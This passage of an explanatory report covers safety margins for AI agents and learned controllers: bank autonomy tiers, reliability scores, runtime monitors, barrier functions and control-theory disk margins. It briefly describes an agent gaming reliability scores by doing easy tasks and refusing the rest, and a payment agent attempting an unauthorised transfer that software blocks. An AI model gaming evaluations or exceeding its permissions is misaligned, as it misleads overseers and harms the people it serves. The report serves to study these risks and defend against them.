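- **Autonomy tier:** from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces.
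- **Operational design domain:** the type of work, data, customers and jurisdiction.
- **Action classes:** the permitted and prohibited actions, drawn from twelve classes that run from reading data to moving money and creating other agents.
- **Controls:** safeguards such as restricted passwords, spending caps and permanent logs.

One example is an agent that examines alerts about possible money laundering in retail accounts. It operates at T2, where a person approves every material action. It may read and analyse case data, draft a report and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer. One of its minimum requirements, which the draft calls floors, is that its reports contain no invented facts. If the agent fails a safety floor, the bank cannot issue the document, however good the agent's average performance.

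The autonomy tier depends on how people behave. A T3 agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it needs it. An agent also counts as T3 if the logs show that reviewers approve its proposals by reflex, even if the software requires approval at every step. To test the reviewers, assessors can insert incorrect proposals, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch.

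Hsu and colleagues also grade the evidence for each of the four parts. At Level 1 the bank relies on its own documents and settings, at Level 2 it tests the agent, and at Level 3 an independent assessor does the testing. The overall level is the lowest of the four, so independent tests of the controls do not raise it if the claim about the domain is untested. The overall level describes the strength of the evidence, not how far the agent is from failure.

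The draft does not specify the numbers that are hardest to set. One example requires the agent to recognise requests outside its domain at a rate "above the mandatory threshold", but gives no figure. Another requires that the agent attempt no catastrophic action during testing. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of test runs, which Hsu and colleagues list as an open question. Banks have not yet tried the scheme on a large scale.

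### Practical advantages

Developers can already collect most of these scores from repeated runs and existing benchmarks, without an operational profile. Separate scores also show them what to work on. A single figure for overall performance would hide that calibration has improved while consistency has hardly changed. A team can respond to overconfidence by sending more cases to a person, but that does little to make repeated attempts agree.

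Separate minimums give regulators criteria that an outsider can check. In March 2026, researchers from the reliability study submitted Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* to NIST, the American standards institute. The comment recommends reporting every dimension and cites aviation, where systems must meet reliability targets before they enter service. The minimums can depend on how the agent is used. A coding assistant that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful if a programmer reviews its work, but the same success rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds unsupervised.

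Some developers could apply such limits when choosing a system. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method for finding the cheapest configuration of an agent. The method rejects any configuration that misses a joint reliability threshold or exceeds a limit on catastrophic failures, even if it meets the usual performance targets.

### Averages inside the scores

The robustness ratio compares two averages, so it can hide large changes in the results of individual tasks. If an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks both before and after its instructions are reworded, its ratio is 1, even if it now fails 20 of the tasks it solved before and solves the 20 it failed. A quarter of the users it originally served would then get a wrong result. The average can also hide one bad wording. If four versions of the instructions leave accuracy at 80% and a fifth cuts it to 40%, the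 average is 72% and the ratio is 0.9, but the ratio for people who use the fifth wording is 0.5.

A ratio measured at one level of stress also doesn't show how much more stress the agent could tolerate. Two agents may both score 0.95 when 20% of tool calls fail, but one may collapse at 25% while the other still works at 50%. To find each agent's limit, the researchers would have to raise the fault rate until accuracy fell below what the job requires. The difference between that rate and the rate expected in use would be a margin in the sense of spare capacity.

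### Thresholds set by judgment

Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum scores but leave the figures to the organisations that use the agents. Researchers who do propose figures rely heavily on judgment. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) recommends minimum levels for a statistic that measures how well judges agree when grading agents. The minimum for exploratory work is 0.67, which follows existing literature. For safety the paper marks 0.70 as its own proposal, and it is unclear why the minimum should be exactly 0.03 higher.

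For the airport sign detector, Pai could derive the permitted miss rate from an acceptable failure probability per flight. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate a minimum outcome consistency, such as 0.8, from an acceptable number of wrong refunds. Until someone does, a consistency margin of 0.05 has no clear meaning in terms of harm, and nobody can say whether it is larger or smaller than a robustness margin of 0.05.

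Measurement error adds to the difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the variation between repeated attempts from the variation between tasks, and presents this analysis as a complement to the four dimensions. With only 26 tasks and an accuracy of about 70%, the choice of tasks alone can produce a standard error of about 9 percentage points. An agent that exceeds a threshold by 2 points on such a test may well fall below it on another set of similar tasks.

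### Gaming and the limits of high scores

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures. In an extreme case, an agent could complete the easiest 10% of tasks and refuse the rest, reporting full confidence in the first group and none in the second. It would be perfectly consistent and predictable, it would break no rules, and it may lose no accuracy when conditions change. Only a separate minimum for accuracy would rule it out, which is one reason the researchers want reliability scores reported alongside accuracy.

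Rabanser and colleagues also caution that people may treat high scores as sufficient for deployment rather than only necessary. An agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. The study also did not test deliberate attacks. Whether a high score is necessary also depends on the task. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm would not want the same ideas every time, so the researchers let users leave out measures that conflict with their purpose.

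Scores also go out of date. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, a claim lasts one month, or until a material change to the model, its tools or its controls. Within that month, the agent can still receive a request unlike any in the tests. Hsu and colleagues therefore expect banks to combine the document with software that checks each action before it takes effect. In one illustration, an agent that handles problem payments tries to transfer money without permission, and the software blocks the transfer and records the attempt.

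## The margin as something maintained during operation

Engineers establish the margins described so far through calculations and tests before a system enters service. In use, tyres wear, lenses get dirty and the weather changes, so the margin can be much smaller than it was on the test track. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that no design-stage evidence can guarantee that a learned system will meet only situations its developers anticipated. Some engineers therefore treat the margin as a quantity that the system must estimate and restore while it runs.

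A mathematical proof of safety no longer applies if its assumptions fail during operation. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) describes an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the seabed and steers around obstacles. Engineers can prove before the mission that the vehicle will neither lose the pipeline nor hit anything, but the proof assumes that the sonar's errors stay within a set bound and that the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts. Murky water can push the sonar's errors past that bound, and a strong current can make the vehicle respond differently than predicted.

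One proposal is to estimate, throughout the mission, the probability that each assumption behind the safety proof still holds. If all the relevant assumptions hold, the proof holds and the mission is safe, so their combined probability is a lower bound on the probability of a safe mission. The actual probability may be higher because a broken assumption is not always dangerous. For example, once the vehicle has detected the obstacle ahead, it no longer matters whether the detector tends to miss obstacles. The proposal is a plan without test results, and it leaves open how the vehicle should react when confidence drops.

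### Two controllers and a monitor

The usual way to maintain a safety margin during operation is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed to try out new controllers safely on critical equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural networks. A high-performance neural network normally controls the system, with a simpler, safe controller as a backup. A runtime monitor selects which of the two drives the motors. It only has to check that the system is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the safe controller can bring it back, so it does not need to evaluate the network's commands.

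Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright. The monitor combines the angles and speeds of the rod and the motor arm into a single number, which is 0 when the system is balanced and at rest and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The margin is 1 minus this number. When the number reaches 1, the safe controller takes over, and control returns to the network only when the number falls below 0.1. Without the gap between these thresholds, control could switch back and forth many times a second. In one trial, a strong push led the network to drive the rod towards falling. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed control.

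A single bad command could in principle carry the rod out of the recoverable region before the next check. To prevent this, the monitor would have to predict the next state, but Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because of tight computing limits. They relied instead on the estimated region being smaller than the real one. When they varied their model's parameters by 5%, they found no unrecoverable state at the edge of the estimated region, though they acknowledge that such sampling cannot prove there is none.

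The learned controller can use only the states from which the backup can recover, so a weak backup restricts a good network. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by providing several backup controllers and computing the recoverable region for the current context as the robot moves. The system stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults. The braking car would need something similar, because rain shrinks the set of states from which its brakes can prevent a collision.

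The backup also has to differ from the component it replaces. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of a learned component are likely to share its faults. Even a different controller is not enough if it depends on the same faulty information as the original. The balancing rod's monitor reads angles from simple position sensors, but a car's emergency brake is of little use if nothing has detected the pedestrian.

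### The barrier condition

Switching between controllers is abrupt. A barrier function allows a more gradual response by restricting the learned controller's commands more tightly as the margin shrinks. The designer chooses a function h of the system's state x such that h(x) ≥ 0 marks the safe states, and then requires

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x),

where α is a positive constant. If α is 0.5 per second, a margin of 10 m may shrink by at most 5 m per second and a margin of 2 m by at most 1 m per second. At zero it may not shrink at all. A margin that starts at h(0) therefore stays at or above h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

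*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) explains why the condition has this form. Some earlier versions did not allow the margin to shrink anywhere in the safe set. That guarantees safety, but it would forbid a car with 40 m to spare from getting down to 39 m.

The guarantee depends on the choice of h. If h is the gap to an obstacle and α is 1 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m meets the condition. The gap is shrinking by 20 m per second, and the condition allows up to 30. On a wet road the car would still crash, so h must account for stopping distance, as the reachability value does.

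Gusts and other disturbances weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the system still stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. For example, if a disturbance can reduce h by an extra 1 m per second and α is 0.5, h can fall no lower than −2 m. A designer who knows the size of the disturbance can add those 2 m to the required distance in advance.

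### Slowing down on a wet night

On a wet night, the braking car detects obstacles at 45 m, so at speed v its margin before any obstacle appears is

h = 45 − (0.5v + v²/8).

Each extra metre per second of speed adds 0.5 + v/4 metres to the stopping distance, so the barrier condition limits acceleration to αh/(0.5 + v/4). The table uses α = 0.5 per second.

| Speed | Safety margin | What the condition allows |
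|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | −15 m | must slow by at least 1.4 m/s² |
| 17.1 m/s | 0 m | no acceleration |
| 16 m/s | +5 m | up to 0.6 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | +9.4 m | up to 1.1 m/s² |
| 12 m/s | +21 m | up to 3.0 m/s² |

As in the earlier calculation of spare capacity, slowing from 20 to about 17 m/s brings the margin to zero. Slowing to just under 15 m/s raises it to 10 m but makes the journey longer.

The car needs about 1.5 s and 27 m to restore the margin if it slows to 17.1 m/s at a comfortable 2 m/s². During that time it could not stop for an obstacle that appeared at the limit of its detection range. A car that drives at 20 m/s out of a dry tunnel into heavy rain is therefore unsafe for a moment, however quickly its monitor reacts. To avoid this, it has to slow down before leaving the tunnel, which requires forecasting the margin as well as measuring it.

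### Predicting safety from camera images

The calculation above assumes a known detection range of 45 m, but a real car would have to infer that range, or its safety more generally, from sensor data. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) estimate the probability that a system will be safe a set number of steps ahead, using only recent camera images and the controller's commands. They tested the method on a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track, a simulated cart that had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a physical, camera-driven "donkey car" that had to stay in its lane.

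To check whether the probabilities could be trusted, they grouped predictions of similar value. For each group, they calculated a bound on the difference between the average prediction and the share of cases that were actually safe. The bound was supposed to hold at least 95% of the time.

| Test system | How often the bound held | Average bound | Unsafe images judged safe: familiar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar, after adaptation |
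|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 96.24% | ±0.092 | 0.4% | 52.8% | 7.1% |
| Cart and pole | 96.09% | ±0.041 | 0.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Donkey car | 98.52% | ±0.063 | 2.7% | 18.3% | 9.2% |

The bounds held slightly more often than required on all three systems. With the racing car's average bound, a group with a predicted safety of 90% would be safe between about 81% and 99% of the time. This range applies to the group, so it does not establish whether the car will stay on the track at a particular bend. The bounds also depend on new data resembling the data used to calculate them.

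The last three columns cover a separate part of the method, which judges whether a single image shows a safe situation. On images that differed strongly from the training data, the racing car's basic image classifier called more than half of the unsafe situations safe. Mao and colleagues reduced this to 7.1% by adjusting the classifier for each image, in one small step, to give more consistent and confident answers on altered copies of that image. The adjustment needs no correct labels, which makes it practical on the road. However, a classifier can be consistently wrong, and the adjustment helped much less on the cart.

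Safety is harder to predict further ahead. For the racing car, the most accurate predictor wrongly forecast safety in 18% of unsafe cases at 60 steps ahead and in 36% at 180 steps. A monitor that warns earlier therefore gives the car more time to react but misses more unsafe cases.

### Forecasting a safety metric

Another approach is to forecast the margin itself, in metres or degrees. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) does this for a simulated aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to taxi along a runway. The aircraft must stay within 5 m of the centreline and point within 5 degrees of it. The monitor forecasts the margin over the next three seconds, roughly the time a person needs to take over, from the aircraft's recent margins, the network's recent outputs, and conditions such as cloud cover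 and time of day.

The forecast is a range of possible values, so the designer can choose how pessimistic to be. The table shows the results of the best forecasting model.

| Requirement | Forecast used for warnings | Violations caught | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Median | 62% | 80% |
| Heading | Pessimistic (99.5th percentile) | 93% | 31% |
| Distance | Median | 98.5% | 99% |
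| Distance | Pessimistic (99.5th percentile) | almost 100% | 92% |

For heading, the pessimistic setting catches most violations but gives more than two false warnings for every correct one. The distance results are much better, perhaps partly because of how the aircraft failed. In many simulations, it followed an imaginary line more than 5 m from the real centreline, and a violation that has already lasted a while is presumably easier to forecast than a sudden turn.

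Sharifi and colleagues forecast the margin of the whole system because many of the network's errors do no harm, as with the hazard boundary. The method needs a reliable measurement of the current margin. In the simulator, the aircraft's true position is always available, but a real aircraft would need satellite positioning or another sensor that does not depend on the network.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

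Many monitors check whether an input resembles the training data instead of estimating the margin. This approach assumes that the network is less reliable on inputs that do not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign detector to distinguish several sources of trouble. A car built for Europe might meet a Chinese sign, which lies outside its operational design domain. It might also meet a rare European sign with only a few examples in the training data, or a sign that the network failed to learn despite being trained on it.

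A monitor that compares images with the training data may well flag the Chinese sign but is likely to miss the sign that the network failed to learn, just as it would miss familiar wet nights. Monitors that use the network's confidence might catch this case, but networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. Checking for unfamiliar inputs also causes false alarms, since a car may handle an oddly painted van well.

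Changes in the car or its surroundings can produce unfamiliar inputs. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, loose sensor mountings and heavier fog than the designers expected. Because such changes can develop over years, they argue that monitoring has to continue throughout a system's life and that its results should feed back into the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe.

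### The monitor's own margin

A monitor protects the system only if it warns early enough for the backup to act, so it needs its own margin, and delay uses up part of that margin. If a monitor adds 0.3 s to the braking car's reaction time, the car travels another 4.5 m at 15 m/s, which is almost half of its 9.4 m margin. The balancing rod moves much faster in relation to its limits, so its monitor runs every 2 ms. The network had to deliver each command within 4 ms, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 ms, leaving 0.024 ms to spare. If the network misses the deadline, the monitor can hand control to the safe controller.

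Missed detections also limit the safety margin. Suppose a learned controller gets into danger on one trip in 1,000, the monitor misses 7% of these cases, and the backup always works. About 7 trips in 100,000 would then end in failure. This assumes the monitor is no more likely to miss dangers that have a particular cause, such as a sensor fault. On a rover that Nesti and colleagues also tested, the network and the monitor both used distances from the same laser scanner, so a faulty scanner could cause errors in both at once.

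Designers can reduce missed detections by accepting more false alarms, as in the heading forecasts, but this is safe only if the backup's response is harmless. *Safe AI* notes that emergency braking can cause severe harm if the car brakes wrongly. The paper therefore requires that braking from any state in the safe set leave the car in that set, where the state includes the car's position relative to the traffic behind it.

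Suppose a human driver follows the braking car 30 m behind, at the same initial speed, and copies its braking after a delay of 1.5 s. If the car slows from 20 to 15 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 m. If it brakes to a standstill, the gap shrinks by 20 × 1.5 = 30 m and the vehicles touch. A monitor that slows the car early is therefore safer than one that waits and then stops it, even if both prevent a collision with the obstacle in front.

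Repeated interventions can also create problems that no single check reveals. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors focus on immediate dangers such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether the vehicle can still complete its mission after each command. For example, a delivery drone that takes a wide detour around every obstacle may run too low on charge to reach a landing site.

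### How people use up a margin

A monitor can restore a margin that rain has reduced, but the people who run the system decide how large that margin should be. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argues that they tend to use it up. Managers push for lower costs, workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move everyday practice towards the boundary of safe operation. Having several layers of protection does not stop this drift, because breaching one has no visible effect while the others still work.

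Rasmussen uses the example of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, harbour design, timetables and docking procedures each made sense to the people responsible, who were trying to work efficiently. Nobody saw how the decisions combined, and a single ordinary act could set off the accident. He concludes that preventing that act would probably only have delayed the accident until something else set it off.

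The operator of a fleet of braking cars would face the same temptation. At 15 m/s, a wet-night trip of 10 km takes about 11 minutes. Raising the limit to 17 m/s saves 78 seconds but reduces the margin from 9.4 m to 0.4 m. If several months pass without an obstacle appearing at the limit of detection, the faster setting will look as safe as the slower one. The nuclear operators also gave up reserve when they used more realistic calculations to raise output.

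*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces this drift in a computer simulation of an organisation under pressure to improve its performance. The simulation shows that Rasmussen's explanation is coherent, but it assumes the pressures he described, so it cannot show how common the drift is. His own evidence comes mainly from accidents, and organisations that kept their margins are less likely to appear in accident reports.

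If Rasmussen is right, adding margin may achieve little, because people will adapt by working closer to the boundary. He mentions radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. Safety could get worse if the new design gives less warning before control is lost. He prefers to make the boundary visible and give people practice in working near it. A display showing that 17 m/s leaves 0.4 m of margin would help a fleet manager see the boundary, if the detection range used to calculate that figure is correct.

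### Capacity to adapt

Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, examines what happens after events push a system past its boundary. He calls a system brittle if its performance then collapses quickly. Graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness, is the ability to stretch and keep working when something unexpected happens. All systems have limited resources and their surroundings keep changing, so he expects every system to face such events eventually.

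Two cars with the same margin on a wet night can respond very differently to fog that their designers never considered. If one car's detection range drops from 45 m to zero, no speed is safe. If the other's drops to 20 m and the car recognises the change, it can continue at 10 m/s and still stop with 2.5 m to spare. A worst-condition margin calculated without fog would not show this difference.

People often supply the missing capacity by noticing trouble early and improvising. According to Woods, this makes systems look less brittle than they are, and managers who do not see the extra work may cut the staff and time it requires. He also describes organisations that explain away evidence of danger, citing the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which followed signs that the system was operating well outside its boundaries.

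Capacity of this kind is hard to measure in advance. An assessor can test a car in fog only if someone has thought of fog, so the test does not show how the car would handle conditions nobody anticipated. Much of the evidence consists of case studies written after people had coped or failed to cope. Woods himself says that the boundary's location is uncertain and keeps changing, which makes it difficult to set a minimum that a regulator could check.

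He replies by proposing to measure, before any surprise occurs, how close the system is to saturation, the point at which it has used up its capacity to respond. A car braking at 3 m/s² on a road that allows 4 m/s² has a quarter of its braking capacity left. If a company has 25 remote operators and 20 of them are helping cars on an ordinary night, five are free. A storm that doubled the requests to 40 would leave 15 cars waiting.

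The reply works well for measurable resources such as braking force, battery charge and staff. But Woods defines the risk of saturation by comparing remaining capacity with present and future demands, and nobody can quantify the demands of an unforeseen event. Spare operators would not help if the storm also cut the radio link to the cars. Companies can look for such weaknesses by deliberately introducing faults, as Jäger and colleagues did, but these tests cover only the faults that testers think of.

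## Whether separately good properties give a margin: results from control theory

A system can meet the minimum for every property and still fail when several things go slightly wrong at once. This has been proved in control theory, the study of systems that use measurements to correct their own behaviour, using examples small enough to analyse completely. In these examples, every separately measured margin is excellent, but the margin of the whole system is close to zero.

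### Gain margin and phase margin

A feedback controller measures what a machine is doing, compares this with what it should be doing, and sends a correcting command. A lane-keeping system, for example, steers right when the car drifts left. The loop of measurement and correction is stable if small deviations die out and unstable if they grow.

Gain is the strength of the loop's response. If a car's wheels turn 10% further than the controller commands, the gain is 1.1 times its design value. The gain margin is the range of such factors within which the loop stays stable. Phase describes the timing of the response. Engineers express a correction's lag behind the deviation as an angle, with 360 degrees for one full cycle of oscillation. The phase margin is the largest lag at which the loop stays stable.

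*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) analyzes a feedback loop that stays stable until its gain reaches 3.6 times the design value or the added lag reaches 29 degrees. At the frequency where this loop would begin to oscillate, a 29-degree lag is a delay of about 0.29 s. A loop is typically required to tolerate a doubling or halving of its gain and an added lag of 45 degrees. Each margin measures how much the gain or lag can change before the loop becomes unstable, with everything else at its design value.

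### A spinning satellite

One of Seiler and colleagues' examples is a simplified satellite with two control channels. Because the satellite spins, each channel also affects the motion that the other is trying to control. A number a, here 10, sets the strength of this interaction. Suppose that the actuators in the two channels respond with 1 + δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the commanded strength. The behaviour of small deviations then depends on the solutions of

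s² + (2 + δ₁ + δ₂)s + (1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + 101·δ₁δ₂) = 0.

A solution with a negative real part means that a deviation dies out, and one with a positive real part means that it grows. The satellite is stable only if both bracketed coefficients are positive.

If δ₂ is zero, the equation becomes (s + 1)(s + 1 + δ₁) = 0, so the satellite is stable for every δ₁ above −1. The same is true of δ₂ when δ₁ is zero. Either actuator alone could lose 99% of its strength, or become a thousand times too strong, without making this model unstable. Each channel's phase margin is 90 degrees, twice the usual requirement.

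| Error in channel 1 | Error in channel 2 | Last coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | none | 1.10 | stable |
| none | −10% | 0.90 | stable |
| +10% | +10% | 2.21 | stable |
| −10% | −10% | 1.81 | stable |
| +10% | −10% | −0.01 | unstable |

With errors of +10% and −10%, one solution is about +0.005, so a deviation doubles roughly every 140 seconds. With +20% and −20%, it doubles every 0.7 seconds. Errors of the same sign do not destabilise the satellite if both are above −100%, so an engineer who weakened both actuators equally would miss the problem.

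Adding the separate effects would also miss the satellite's instability, which comes entirely from the product δ₁δ₂. One error raises the last coefficient by 0.1 and the other lowers it by 0.1, so addition predicts no change. In the braking example, by contrast, adding the losses from darkness and rain correctly predicts the collision on a wet night.

For other values of a, the factor 101 becomes 1 + a². The separate margins do not depend on a, but the largest equal and opposite errors that the satellite tolerates are 1/√(1 + a²), or 71% when a is 1, 10% when a is 10, and 1% when a is 100. Therefore, no minimum for the separate margins, however strict, can guarantee any particular joint margin. Real actuators have delays and limits, so no real channel would have margins this good, but one model in which the separate tests fail to reveal the danger is enough for the proof.

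### An optimal regulator with an optimal estimator

The satellite's trouble comes from two similar channels, but in 1978 the control theorist John Doyle published an example in which combining two different components, each the best of its kind, causes the trouble.

The linear-quadratic regulator computes commands that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. It has guaranteed margins if it receives the machine's exact state, such as its position and speed. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) gives these margins as any gain above half the design value and a phase error of up to 60 degrees. In practice, sensors are noisy and measure only part of the state. The Kalman filter estimates the state from these measurements, with the smallest possible average squared error if its model of the machine and the noise is correct. Engineers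 commonly feed the filter's estimates to the regulator, and the combination also minimises the average of the regulator's weighted sum.

Doyle's machine has two state variables, is unstable without control, and has a sensor for only one of the variables. Let q be the weight that the regulator gives to deviations, and let σ be the strength of the random disturbances that the filter expects. The two designs then have the strengths

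f = 2 + √(4 + q) for the regulator and d = 2 + √(4 + σ) for the filter.

Suppose the actuator responds with m times the strength that the designer assumed. The equation for the deviations is now of fourth degree, and its constant term must be positive for the loop to be stable:

1 + (1 − m)fd > 0, so m < 1 + 1/(fd).

Both f and d are always greater than 4, so the gain can never rise by as much as 1/16, or 6.25%.

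| q and σ | f and d | Rise in gain that causes instability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 12.2 | 0.67% |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 0.09% |

When q and σ are 1, the gain cannot fall below about 0.92 times its design value either. With perfect knowledge of the state, the same regulator would tolerate any gain above 0.47 times that value. The margin disappears because the filter predicts the effect of each command from a model in which m is 1. If the actuator is stronger than that, the predictions are wrong, and the regulator acts on inaccurate estimates of the state. The regulator's guarantee applies only when the state is known exactly, and the filter only estimates it.

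Doyle's example is somewhat special because the same random disturbance pushes both state variables equally. If the disturbance enters only where the command does, the design with q and σ at 1 is still fragile, with a stable range of about 0.91 to 1.08. But the designer can widen this to roughly 0.52 to 6 by designing the filter for disturbances a million times stronger. The filter then estimates the state poorly under the real noise, but the whole system is more robust. In Doyle's original example, no choice of q and σ achieves this. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) points out that stable machines can have the same problem. Engineers who combine a regulator with a filter therefore have to check the margins of each design.

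### Disk margins

A single channel can have the same weakness, because its gain and phase can change together. Seiler and colleagues show measurements from many hard disk drives that differ from the design model in both respects at high frequencies. The disk margin covers such combinations. It multiplies the loop's response by a complex number f, whose length is the change in gain and whose angle is the change in phase. In the most common version,

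f = (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), for every complex number δ with |δ| < α.

For α below 2, these values of f fill a disk that contains 1, the design value. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable at every point inside the disk. If L(jω) is the loop's response to an oscillation of frequency ω, then

α = min over ω of 2·|1 + L(jω)| / |1 − L(jω)|.

A loop is on the edge of instability when its response L(jω) equals −1 at some frequency, so α is small if L(jω) comes close to −1 at any frequency.

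The loop with a 29-degree phase margin has a disk margin of 0.46. This guarantees stability for gains between 0.63 and 1.59 times the design value, for lags up to about 26 degrees, and for every combination of gain and lag inside the disk. A 23% rise in gain together with a 23-degree lag is just outside the disk and makes the loop unstable, although the loop remains stable under a 250% rise or a 28-degree lag alone.

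A loop can tolerate large changes in gain or phase separately but only small changes in both together. Seiler and colleagues give an example that remains stable when its gain alone is multiplied by 0.2 to 2.1, or when a phase lag of up to 45 degrees alone is added, so it meets the usual requirements. But its frequency response passes close to −1, and a 10% rise in gain combined with a lag of about 5 degrees brings it to the edge of instability.

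They explain that loops with good gain and phase margins but a poor joint margin caused little trouble when engineers designed controllers by hand from graphs, because those controllers had too few adjustable parameters to produce such loops. A computer searching through a rich class of controllers can improve the gain and phase margins while making the joint margin worse. The gain and phase margins measure the distance to the failure boundary in two directions, and the boundary can move closer in the directions between them. A neural network has far more adjustable parameters than a classical controller, so training one to improve these two margins could carry the same risk.

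To find the multi-loop disk margin of a system with several channels, engineers give each channel its own f and let each f vary independently. This margin shows the satellite's weakness. When both inputs can vary, the guaranteed range of gains is only 0.905 to 1.105. When both outputs can vary as well, the system tolerates gain changes of only about 5%.

The loss is often less severe. In an aircraft pitch controller that Seiler and colleagues analyse, the guaranteed range is 0.44 to 2.26 when one point varies and 0.65 to 1.54 when three points vary at once. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems*, which studies a rolling oscillation of aircraft, reports margins for one loop at a time and for both loops together. With one controller, stability is guaranteed when the gains in both loops vary independently between about 0.52 and 14 times their design values, which is almost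 as good as the ideal regulator. Separate margins can therefore be a fair guide to the joint margin, but an engineer must calculate both to know whether they are.

### When separate checks are enough

With a = 0, the satellite's equation becomes (s + 1 + δ₁)(s + 1 + δ₂) = 0. Each factor contains only one error, so the satellite is stable exactly when each channel is stable. Separate checks are enough because the requirements are independent and the channels do not interact. If the separate margins also have comparable units, the smallest is the margin of the whole system.

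Even errors that don't interact can together exhaust a margin if they use up the same reserve, as darkness and rain do for the braking car. An engineer can still study such errors separately if their losses add up to less than the original margin, but this method would fail for the satellite.

Separate checks can also work for parts that interact, if engineers know a limit on how strongly they interact. *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (2026) applies this idea to networks of systems with neural controllers. One version of its method limits each controller's response according to how strongly its system affects neighbouring systems. When a system joins or leaves the network, only the controllers whose coupling limits have changed need new settings. Another version uses a limit on the coupling of the whole network, which can allow the controllers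 more freedom but requires information from every system.

Similarly, once a joint analysis has established the range of 0.905 to 1.105, the satellite's engineers could test each actuator separately against it. This check is reliable because the range, unlike "any gain above zero", comes from analyzing the whole system rather than one channel.

The choice of what to test separately also matters. Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, criticised methods that convert a multichannel system into almost independent single loops. This makes the design easier, but the loops' margins apply to mathematical combinations of signals, not to the physical inputs and outputs where errors occur. A small actuator error can therefore destabilise a system whose converted loops all look robust.

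If none of these conditions holds, engineers have to perturb everything at once, and their choice of perturbations affects what they find. If they draw the satellite's two errors at random from within ±20%, about one combination in five is unstable, so 20 random tests would miss the problem only about 1% of the time. Within ±10%, only about one combination in 40,000 is unstable, and 20 random tests would almost certainly miss it. Testing the four extreme combinations would find it. But the number of extreme combinations doubles with each added error, so 20 errors give about a million, and in other systems the worst case may lie between the extremes.

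For linear systems, engineers can calculate the margin instead. The multi-loop disk margin depends on the structured singular value, which is hard to compute exactly, but efficient algorithms can bound it from above and below. Simpler tests that use only the overall size of the errors are safe but often too pessimistic, because they allow for errors that could not occur. Lehtomaki reduced this pessimism by including what engineers know about the form of the errors. That knowledge has to come from the physics of the machine, and he warned that translating it into the required mathematics is difficult.

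### Safe systems from imperfect parts

The quality of the parts alone does not determine the quality of the whole, so a good system can have imperfect parts. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues argue that engineers should accept such parts and calculate their combined effect on the system.

One example is a processor that runs several control tasks and sometimes finishes one too late. Traditional analysis treats every missed deadline as a failure. Xu and colleagues instead allow certain patterns of misses, such as those with at least m deadlines met in every k, and specify whether the controller repeats its last command or sends none after a miss. They then calculate how far the machine could depart from its ideal path. If a car travelling at 20 m/s gets a new steering command every 50 ms, it covers one extra metre on an old command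 for each missed deadline. This may not matter on a straight road, but it might in a sharp turn.

Xu and colleagues also warn against relying on stability alone. A stable car eventually returns to its lane, but it may swerve into oncoming traffic first, so they measure the largest departure over a limited period. By the same reasoning, they propose combining a fast but inaccurate network on the vehicle with a slower, more accurate one in a data centre according to the effect on the vehicle's path. The airport sign detector that could miss one image in ten was acceptable for a similar reason. Both conclusions depend on an accurate description of how the parts interact, including whether their errors tend to occur together.

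### Neural-network controllers

The satellite and Doyle's example also disprove any general rule that learned controllers with good separate margins have good joint margins. A neural network can closely approximate a linear controller, so a rule that fails for linear controllers also fails for networks.

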